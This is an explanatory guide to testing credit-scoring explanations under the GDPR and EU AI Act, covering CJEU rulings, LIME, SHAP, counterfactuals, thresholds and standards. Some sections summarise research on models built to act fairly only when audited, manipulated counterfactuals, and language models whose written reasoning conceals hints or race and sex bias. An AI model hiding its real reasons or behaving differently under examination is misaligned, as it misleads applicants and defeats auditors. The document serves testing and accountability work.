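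The first case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ because of her SCHUFA score. According to datenrecht.ch, a legal news site, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld details of the data. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court thereby rejected the view that the agency had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision.

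The ruling reduced the need for Article 86, as Wendehorst and Dorffner acknowledge. If the bank's scorer refuses everyone below the cut-off, the GDPR right to an explanation applies. If a loan officer with the training and authority to disagree really examines the file, that right may not apply, but Article 86 can. A bank that handles some cases each way would be wise to write explanations that satisfy both laws.

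The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and reported a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently indicated the opposite.

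In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The company must provide an explanation even if the system is complicated. The CJEU added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

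The words "actually applied" matter most to a tester. They make accuracy part of the legal requirement, so a clear letter that describes a different calculation does not comply. The judges also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the good score it reported and the bad score that led to the refusal, if the Austrian court confirmed that difference.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. Most applicants could do little with this material, but it is close to what testers need, because they can't check an explanation against a formula they haven't seen.

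Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case. The bank therefore can't refuse every request just by claiming a trade secret, but it doesn't have to include its formula in every reply.

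### Two common kinds of explanation

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, creates many altered copies of an applicant's record and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and reports the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

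SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a method from game theory for sharing a payout among players. It starts from a reference score, replaces the reference values with the applicant's own values one at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. For input *i* among *n* inputs, the share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

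Here *S* runs over every set of inputs that excludes *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values.

The table uses the toy formula, *z* = −1 + *m* − 0.5*d*, and the applicant with an income of 3,000 euros and three overdrawn months, whom the lender refused at 0.62. It compares her first with approved borrowers, who on average earn 3,500 euros and have one overdrawn month, and then with all the bank's customers, who average 4,000 euros and 2.5 overdrawn months.

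| | Compared with approved borrowers | Compared with all customers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Effect of her income | −9 points | −18 points |
| Effect of her overdrafts | −17 points | −5 points |
| Her score | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The main reason for the refusal is overdrafts in one column and income in the other, although both are correct applications of the method to the same formula. An attribution without its reference group is therefore incomplete, and a bank could choose the group that gives the less embarrassing reason. The test plan should specify the reference group in advance.

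A counterfactual explanation instead names a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, search for a changed record *x*′ that minimises

λ · ( *f*(*x*′) − *y*′ )² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term is small when the model's score *f*(*x*′) is close to the target *y*′, such as the cut-off. The second is the distance between *x*′ and the real record *x*. The search raises λ, the weight on reaching the target, until the score is close enough. In the example, the applicant would have needed about 348 euros more income or one fewer overdrawn month. The judges in the Dun & Bradstreet case thought this kind of information could be sufficient.

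### Requesting an explanation

A tester should begin by asking for an explanation of the decision. With the bank's agreement, testers ask about trial applications at a branch, by phone and online. They use ordinary language ("Why did you turn me down?") and don't cite any legal article, since most applicants won't.

Suppose a bank receives 50 requests for an explanation. It gives 41 specific answers within a month, sends six standard letters about "various factors" and doesn't reply to the other three, so it has answered 82% properly. The GDPR normally allows one month for a reply, while Article 86 of the AI Act sets no deadline. The tester should find the cause of each of the nine failures, because fixing a system that deleted the record is different from training a branch employee to recognise a request for an explanation.

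The bank must also be able to reconstruct the decision. This requires the original inputs, model version and score, and any action by a loan officer, because rescoring the applicant today may give a different result. Disputes over explanations can last for years. In CK's case, an Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her better information, and litigation over enforcing that decision was still going on in 2025.

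### Checking the explanation against the model

Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant by letter that 200 euros more monthly income would have led to approval. The tester takes the record used for the refusal, adds 200 euros to the monthly income, recalculates any input that depends on income, and runs the same version of the scorer. If the result is an approval, the statement is true. The tester repeats this for 100 letters chosen at random and finds that 83 of the statements are true.

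The bank has misinformed the other 17 applicants. Some may work extra hours for months, apply again and receive another refusal. Allowing for sampling error, probably between 74% and 89% of the statements in all such letters are true.

An acceptance threshold of 80% would make little sense for this check, because the bank can test a counterfactual statement on its own model before it sends the letter. The bank can't avoid every wrong refusal, since it can't know who will repay, but a false statement is a defect in the explanation software. Like most findings in a penetration test, it has a cause that a programmer can find and fix.

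One likely cause is the search described above. In the toy formula, an applicant with an income of 2,600 euros and two overdrawn months has a score of 0.65. An extra 200 euros raises it to 0.69, which a search with a loose tolerance might accept as close enough to 0.70. The lender would still refuse her, because she needs about 247 euros extra. The letter could also be wrong because the explanation software uses last year's model.

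A true explanation can still be unhelpful. If the letter gives a figure of 900 euros when 250 would have been enough, the applicant may give up. The tester should therefore also try smaller changes, and count the letters that recommend something impossible, such as being ten years younger. The letter should make clear that it describes the past decision, because the same amount may no longer be enough if the bank retrains the scorer.

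Attributions are harder to test, because "overdrafts were the main reason" doesn't predict a particular decision. The tester can replace one input at a time with its reference value and see which change moves the score most. For the applicant in the table, with approved borrowers as the reference, replacing the overdraft value raises the score from 0.62 to 0.82 and replacing the income value raises it to 0.73, so the attribution passes. If a model's inputs interact strongly, changing one at a time can give misleading results, so the tester should also try combinations.

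An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still describe a wrong decision. If the data supplier invented the third overdrawn month, a letter that mentions three overdrawn months is accurate about the data the scorer used. It also gives the applicant a chance to notice the error, which a letter citing only "account behaviour" would not.

### Stability and disagreement

Adding one euro to an applicant's income shouldn't change the main reason for a refusal. To check this, the tester makes a trivial change to each record, keeps the pairs of original and altered records whose scores barely differ, and counts how often the main reason changes. Pairs with very different scores need separate treatment, because a large change in score should also change the explanation. LIME draws its altered copies of a record at random, so two applicants with identical files could receive different reasons.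 The tester should therefore run it several times on the same record.

A stable explanation may still conflict with one from another method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the explanations often differed on which inputs mattered most and in which direction they pushed the prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into this problem in their own work. Many resolved the conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

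Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the table with two reference groups shows. When they do, a provider who tries several and reports one has made a choice that the applicant can't see. The bank should record the method and its settings before it looks at the results.

### Explanations designed to mislead

A dishonest provider can go further and build a model that behaves well only when someone examines it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes models that based decisions on a sensitive trait alone, such as race in the COMPAS data and gender in German Credit. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial records, many of which look unlike real people. The researchers trained a detector to recognise such records and send them to a second, harmless model, while real people's records still went to the biased one.

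LIME ranked the sensitive trait first for the openly biased model, but almost always ranked an irrelevant input first for the disguised version. The attack was less effective against SHAP but still often worked. The models were deliberately extreme, so the study shows that this deception is possible, not that lenders practise it.

Counterfactuals do not offer complete protection. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and three colleagues trained models whose counterfactuals appeared to require similar changes from different groups. When the starting record was altered slightly, the counterfactual search found a much easier way for the favoured group to gain approval.

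A provider may not even need a trick model to produce a convenient explanation, because many models predict repayment about equally well but rely on different inputs. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Redyuk and colleagues (2025) automated the search for an accurate model with such an explanation. For inputs open to this manipulation, a guided search found such models about three times as fast as random sampling. Every explanation may be faithful to the chosen model, so a fidelity test won't expose the practice, but a record of the rejected models might.

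Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), a team of computer scientists and lawyers, make the broadest objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They consider cases in which the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests, as a bank and a refused applicant do. They argue that explanations added after the fact are too ambiguous to serve the law's purposes in these cases, because the provider chooses the method, settings and reference data, and there is no agreed correct answer to check the explanations against. An examiner with full access to the model could test it directly and wouldn't need the explanation.

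The argument is strong against attributions but weaker against counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can check whether 200 euros would have changed the decision. The bank still chooses which true statement to send, and might mention income when a different postcode would also have reversed the refusal. The applicant can't check the statement herself because she can't run the model.

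*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adapts LIME to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data or model used. A bank could in principle prove that an explanation came from the model it had committed to use. The proof wouldn't show that LIME was a good choice or that the applicant understood the result.

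For now, the tester should work with the model that makes live decisions, not a copy supplied for explanations. To check for the kind of deception Slack and colleagues built, the tester changes a sensitive trait or its proxies in realistic records and compares the results. If the decisions change but the explanations never mention the trait, the explanations can't be trusted.

### Whether readers can use the explanation

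Testing what people can do with a letter is better than asking whether they found it helpful, which measures how they feel about it. The tester can ask volunteers which data the bank used and what would have changed the result, then plant an error, such as an extra overdrawn month, and see who notices.

Suppose 62 of 100 volunteers spot the error with the new letter and 45 of another 100 spot it with the old one. The improvement is 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 31. Bank employees would be poor substitutes for these volunteers, who should include people with limited financial knowledge and people who aren't native speakers.

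More detail can make readers worse at catching mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its estimate, and others saw only the result. People shown a simple formula were better at predicting what the model would do, but no better at deciding when to follow it. People who could see how the model calculated its estimate were also worse at correcting a large error on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that information overload was the reason.

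The participants were ordinary internet users with no career at stake, so loan officers might behave differently. But the study gives the bank good reason not to assume that a dashboard of weights satisfies Article 14. The bank could give its officers 40 files, ten of them with wrong scores, and randomly assign half the officers to see explanations. The tester should count both the errors officers catch and the correct scores they override, because an officer who overrides every score would catch all ten errors.

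### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent explanation of its own decision without describing what caused that decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

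Those figures come from tests designed to expose hidden influences, so they aren't rates for everyday use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) planted no hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and counted the pairs where a model argued plausibly for contradictory answers. The rates ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13% for GPT-4o mini. This method misses any hidden influence that leaves the two answers consistent.

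Karvonen and Marks ran hiring experiments, which come closer to a high-risk use. They reported that the models were biased by race and sex but that their written reasoning showed no sign of it. A tester who read the reasoning would therefore still have needed the name-swap test.

Language models also have trouble giving counterfactual explanations of their own decisions. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models to change an input so that their own prediction would change. The edits usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models typically made edits too small to alter the prediction. A loan applicant given such an explanation would be told to make either a discouragingly large change or one too small to reverse the decision.

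All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the same test works for them too. The bank changes the fact that the model gave as its reason, runs the case again several times, and checks whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. A safer option for the bank's numerical scorer is to calculate the reasons with ordinary software, use the language model only to phrase them, and compare every figure in the finished letter with the calculation.

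### What explanations give away

An accurate explanation can undo a defence against confidentiality attacks. Returning only "approved" or "refused" makes the toy formula harder to copy, but two exact counterfactuals reveal the whole cut-off. Suppose one applicant with three overdrawn months learns that she needed an income of 3,347 euros, and another with two learns that he needed 2,847. Each overdrawn month therefore raises the required income by 500 euros, and an applicant with none needs 1,847. A fraudster who sees both explanations can work out exactly how much income to invent.

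Explanations can also help people copy larger models. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) studied explanations that reveal a model's gradient (how fast the score changes with each input). They proved that the number of queries needed to copy a certain type of small neural network depends on the size of its hidden layer, not on the number of inputs. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) showed in *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations* that counterfactuals also allow accurate copies from relatively few queries.

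Explanations can also expose people in the training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) found that gradient-based attributions helped an attacker infer whether someone's record was in the training set. Methods that alter inputs leaked less. Explanations that show similar past cases posed the most obvious danger, because they can reveal actual training records. For example, a letter comparing a refused loan applicant with three former borrowers might help her understand the decision, but it would also disclose the borrowers' data.

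To measure the extra risk from explanations, the tester runs the earlier extraction and membership tests twice, once with decisions alone and once with explanations added. Both tests should use the letters the bank actually sends, since a full list of SHAP values reveals far more than one sentence about income.

The bank can reduce the leak without misleading anyone by verifying identities, limiting repeated trial applications, and rounding income targets up to the next 100 euros. It would then tell the applicant who needs 247 euros more that 300 would have been enough, which is true but less exact. Rounding to the nearest hundred would make the explanation false, because 200 euros would not have been enough.

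## How test results are judged: thresholds, standards and conformity assessment

The bank now has a result for every check, and somebody has to decide whether the scorer may go into service. The AI Act determines who decides and what the file must contain. These rules are already law and will bind the bank from December 2027. The Act lets the provider set the thresholds for passing, and nearly all the standards that might narrow the choice are still drafts. The methods described below for setting thresholds therefore come from statistical practice.

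### Setting thresholds when the law gives no numbers

The thresholds that Article 9(8) requires need reasons a supervisor could follow. One way to start is to convert error rates into numbers of people affected. If 50,000 creditworthy people apply to the bank each year, each percentage point of wrong refusals means 500 people are denied a loan.

The bank can also compare the scorer with its own staff. Suppose loan officers decide the 1,000 test files without seeing the scores and refuse 130 of them (13%). A limit of 12% would then require the scorer to do slightly better than the officers. But the comparison makes the officers look better than they are, because everyone in the test set got a loan under the bank's earlier process. The comparison also can't justify a gap between groups, since the officers may have the same bias as the scorer.

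Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, so the scorer should probably also be compared with the available alternatives. If the bank has already built a version that refuses 9% of repaying applicants and approves no more defaulters, it will struggle to defend a limit of 12%.

Article 9(8) leaves open how to allow for chance. Under a lenient rule, the bank compares the measured value with the threshold. Under a strict rule, it compares the worst value that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For a wrong-refusal rate of 11% among 1,000 applicants, the 95% upper bound is

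0.11 + 1.645 · √(0.11 · 0.89 / 1000) ≈ 0.126

The table applies both rules to the bank's results, with thresholds invented for the example.

| Check | Threshold | Measured | Worst compatible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals on unaltered data | At most 12% | 11% | 12.6% |
| Equal-opportunity gap | At most 5 points | 2 points | 5.3 points |
| Robust accuracy under the tested attack | At least 65% | 70% | 67.6% |
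| Equal-opportunity gap under attack | At most 10 points | 20 points | 24.7 points |
| True statements in refusal letters | All | 83% | 77% |

The scorer passes three of the five checks on the measured values, but only one on the worst values compatible with the test results. A larger test could change that. If the measured rate of wrong refusals stayed at 11%, testing about 2,650 applicants would lower its upper bound to 12%.

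Under the lenient rule, applicants bear the risk that a small test missed a problem, while the strict rule makes the provider pay for a bigger test. The strict rule fits better with Article 11, which requires documentation that demonstrates compliance. But if a group has only 40 members in the test set, even a perfectly fair scorer would almost never pass the strict rule for that group. In such cases the bank could record the uncertainty, explain why it considers the risk acceptable, and commit to retesting once it has enough new cases.

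### When a repair for one check worsens another

The bank tried to defend the scorer with adversarial training. This raised robust accuracy from 70% to 77%, but it also widened the equal-opportunity gap on unaltered data from 2 points to 6, which is over the limit.

The test results show how common attacks must be before this defence helps people overall. Of the 500 repaying applicants in group B, the original scorer wrongly refuses 60 on unaltered data and 200 under attack. The retrained scorer refuses 85 and 160. If an attacker alters a share *s* of the applications, the expected numbers of wrong refusals are

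- original scorer: 60 + 140*s*
- retrained scorer: 85 + 75*s*

The two are equal when *s* is about 0.38, so the defence benefits group B only if attackers alter more than about 38% of its applications. For group A the threshold is about 14%. Someone inside the data supplier might alter that many applications for a day, but is unlikely to do so for a year.

That is a reason not to use the retrained scorer, but both versions exceed the 10-point limit under attack. The original has a gap of 20 points and the retrained version has a gap of 18. The bank needs a different kind of safeguard. For example, the supplier could attach a digital signature to each record so that the bank can detect any later change. This wouldn't affect decisions on genuine records. It also wouldn't stop an insider from altering records before the supplier signs them, so the bank might also have loan officers review refusals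 just below the cut-off. The tester would then repeat the attack on the whole process, including the officers' reviews.

If no version passes every check, the bank can delay the launch or restrict the scorer to applicants for whom it works well. It can also change a threshold, as long as it records the old value, the new value and the reason, and then tests on fresh data.

### What goes into the file

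The bank must complete the technical documentation described in Annex IV before the scorer goes into service. The documentation must describe the test procedures and test data, and give the metrics for accuracy, robustness, compliance with the other requirements and potentially discriminatory impacts. It must also include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

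The Act requires the technical documentation to include "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", which most naturally includes reports of failed tests. If a bank tested 20 versions of its scorer and only one passed, a file containing only the successful report would give a supervisor a false picture of how the bank found that version. The signature shows who is responsible for a report, but that person need not be independent, because the Act lets developers test their own system.

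Besides a justification for the choice of metrics, the annex requires the provider to state how accurate the system is for specific groups and to record any trade-offs it made between technical solutions to meet the requirements. The bank's choice between the original and the retrained scorer is such a trade-off, so the file should include the calculation of *s*.

If the provider hasn't applied harmonised standards, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the whole file. In 2026 the European Union extended this option to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the limits for small and medium-sized enterprises. Notified bodies must accept the form. Providers must keep the file for ten years after placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

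### Who checks before market entry

For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure called internal control. No outside body has to see the test results before the system is used. The provider verifies its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that development and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and registers the system.

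The Act's recitals justify restricting outside assessment in an initial phase on the grounds that professional certifiers have limited experience with these risks. The Commission may later require outside assessment for more uses.

The rules for biometric systems are stricter. Their providers may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications issued by the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments, must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. No such standards are available yet, so a company certifying an emotion-recognition system today would need a notified body. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

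Products covered by Annex I follow the procedure in their own sectoral law. For example, the body that assesses a surgical robot as a medical device checks the AI requirements in the same assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps that option only for manufacturers that also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The option has little practical value until such standards or specifications exist.

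### What the authorities may see and test

Outside bodies have considerable powers, most of which require them to try less intrusive methods first.

| Body | Documents and data | Model or code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body (Annex VII) | The file, and full access to training, validation and test data where necessary | The trained model and its parameters, if other means have proved insufficient | Can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
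| Market surveillance authority (Article 74) | The same | Source code, if it is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient | Can test under general market surveillance law |
| Fundamental-rights authority (Article 77) | Documents, through the market surveillance authority | No direct access | Can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test if the documents are insufficient |

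The bank's market surveillance authority will normally be its financial supervisor. Article 74 expressly mentions source code but not a model's parameters. This is an odd choice for trained models, because the code may reveal very little about why the scorer refuses someone. General market surveillance law also lets authorities demand technical data, so the supervisor could probably obtain the parameters.

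Suppose a national equality body, one of the fundamental-rights authorities, receives complaints from refused applicants in group B. Under the amended Article 77, it can ask the supervisor for the bank's group results, and the supervisor must obtain them from the bank if necessary. If the file reports the gap only on unaltered data, the equality body could request a test of the system under attack.

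The European Commission's AI Office generally has exclusive responsibility for supervising systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company develops both the model and the system. For instance, it would supervise a recruitment tool that a model developer built on its own model. Exceptions include systems that financial institutions provide in connection with their financial services.

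Under Article 82, the supervisor can order measures against a system that has passed every check and complies with the Act if the system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### When the provider must test again

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If the bank's first assessment states that it will retrain the scorer every quarter on new repayment records, with the same inputs and thresholds, routine retraining within that plan shouldn't count as a substantial modification. Adding social media data would fall outside the plan and could require a new assessment. The bank should still rerun the tests after each retraining, because the plan covers only versions that pass.

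Where a notified body has issued a certificate, the provider needs that body's approval for changes that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems. The body must reassess the system before extending a certificate.

Serious incidents also lead to new tests. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discriminatory refusals can qualify even if nobody attacked the scorer. The provider generally has to report such an incident within 15 days of learning of it, and then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer who overwrote the faulty scorer with a retrained version before reporting the incident could therefore break the law, so the bank should store a copy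 of every version it uses.

Between these events, the provider follows a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to the bank.

### Fines

A provider that breaches its main duties for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of 2 billion euros, the maximum would be 60 million. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority or notified body is a separate breach, with a maximum fine of 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover. A bank that left failed tests out of a reply to its supervisor could face that fine even if the scorer complied.

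For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps for both of these fines. Member states may also issue warnings and use other non-monetary measures. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies it supervises, for example to make them submit to an inspection.

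### When the Cyber Resilience Act is enough

The Cyber Resilience Act could apply to a credit scorer that a software company sells to banks as an installed program. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the essential security requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. The 2026 amendments added the same rule to Article 42 of the AI Act by referring to these conditions.

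The third condition determines whether the shortcut covers attacks on the model. A declaration that dealt only with passwords, encryption and software updates couldn't demonstrate the protection required by Article 15(5), because it wouldn't cover poisoned training data or adversarial examples. A recital of the AI Act supports this reading, since it includes data poisoning and adversarial attacks among the AI-specific weaknesses that the cybersecurity risk assessment should consider. The software company therefore still has to test for attacks on the model, but it can present the evidence under one law instead of two.

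Some products, such as medical devices covered by the EU's medical device rules, can't use the shortcut because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them. For the products it does cover, practical help is only beginning to arrive. The first European standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Guidelines on how the two laws fit together are planned, according to a list on IPEX, a platform through which the EU's parliaments exchange documents.

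### The state of the standards in December 2026

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards bodies, draft the text and open it to public comment in an enquiry. Their national members then hold a formal vote. Once the standard is published, the Commission reviews it and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Only this citation creates a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's guidance, the presumption shifts the burden onto public authorities "to disprove conformity".

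CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and the extended August 2025 deadline, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The first standard to be cited was EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development that month.

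The table follows the numbering in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, dated July 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published, and cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
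| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft |
| Further parts of prEN 18229 | Accuracy and robustness | In development, but absent from the July list |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | Draft |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Draft |

The part numbers of prEN 18229 can be confusing because they have changed. An older scheme had only two parts, with accuracy and robustness in Part 2, and DIN still lists the draft that way. In the newer scheme, Part 2 covers transparency. A test plan that cites "prEN 18229-2" should therefore include the title as well.

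Neither the July data sheet nor the Parliament's October timeline gives a vote result or a publication date for any of the drafts. EN 18286 was already on the list of published standards in July, so its citation came at least about three months after publication. The remaining drafts would need to complete the enquiry, the vote and the Commission's review within a year to be useful on 2 December 2027, and providers would need time to apply them.

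The one cited standard helps the bank very little. It supports the quality management duty in Article 17, not the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, so it creates no presumption that any test result in the bank's file is good enough. Financial institutions can also meet most of the Article 17 duty by following their existing governance rules.

The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, a widely known standard for managing AI in an organisation, and found that its concept of risk and its objectives differ too much from those of the Act for the standard to fill the gap. A certificate under it may show that a bank is well organised, but it doesn't prove compliance with Article 17.

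### Who should make these choices

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards, and that the public can't see who the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and have consultants disclose their clients. It also called for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests.

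The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The campaign group concluded from these rulings that the drafting process must meet the same principles of openness.

Since 1985, legislators have set the essential requirements in EU product laws, and standards bodies have worked out the technical details. In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission argued that this technical work needs people with industry expertise, and that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems. It said that cited standards have legal effects but drafts and minutes don't, and that disclosing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

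Technical flexibility helps testers. A projected gradient attack suits a neural network but fails on decision trees, and standards bodies can update a standard to reflect that sooner than legislators can amend a law. It would also make little sense for legislators to set the same limit on robust accuracy for credit scorers and surgical robots.

The objection is strongest where a standard would decide how much harm is acceptable. If a cited standard allowed a 5-point equal-opportunity gap, an authority that considered 5 points unfair would have to overcome the presumption of conformity. Setting that limit requires statistical knowledge, but statistics can't determine how many extra wrong refusals one group should have to accept. If the standard left the number out, each provider would set its own limit in private, which would be no more democratic.

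According to a March 2025 questionnaire cited by the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half the experts on the joint committee that writes the AI standards. This evidence is limited because the Commission has no official statistics, the results are on a restricted platform, and "independents" could include consultants with undisclosed clients. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting. However, an association of small businesses chairs the working group that drafts the risk management and conformity assessment standards, which is evidence against total control by big technology firms.

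In February 2025 about a dozen Commission staff reviewed the content of all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fit together. Their checklist requires tests to be reproducible and the wording to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard could meet both criteria if it specified exactly how to calculate a gap but set no limit on its size.

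The Commission could also write the rules itself, as "common specifications" under Article 41. One ground for doing so is that standards do not sufficiently address fundamental-rights concerns. In its reply, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would make it clearer who is politically responsible for the choices, but the Commission would have to produce the technical detail quickly.

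The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took the transparency argument seriously from early on. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society. But she encouraged it to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request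 on 27 November. The request leaves the standards bodies in charge of drafting, so even full compliance would let the public see how those bodies make decisions but not vote on them.

### What compliance costs, and who can do the testing

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth 170,000 euros. Verification would add 3,000 to 7,500 euros, bringing the total to about 5% to 9% of the system's value. A supporting study for the Commission estimated that a completely new quality management system would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros, plus about 71,000 euros a year to maintain.

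These estimates predate the final text and the draft standards, so they are a poor basis for a test budget. The 2026 amending regulation describes the compliance burden as heavier than expected. For the bank, much of the cost will depend on the size of the tests. For example, loan officers would need about 440 hours to review 2,650 files at ten minutes each.

There is no good figure for how many qualified testers Europe has, but indirect evidence points to a shortage. Most respondents to the survey on robustness audits had little experience with such audits. The legislators also let notified bodies that already work under product safety laws assess AI systems before they are designated under the AI Act, if their competence has been checked and they apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

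A general designation won't be enough for notified bodies, because a new Annex XIV divides the work by use and by technology. It has separate codes for systems that process structured data, systems that process images and video, and generative AI. A body assessing face recognition therefore needs the right technology code as well as the one for remote biometric identification. This should keep out bodies that lack the relevant skills, but it may also leave providers of unusual systems with few bodies to choose from.

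The bank doesn't need a notified body, and the Act sets no professional qualification for the people who sign the bank's test reports. The bank's financial supervisor must have staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but under internal control they might not examine the scorer until months after it starts refusing people.
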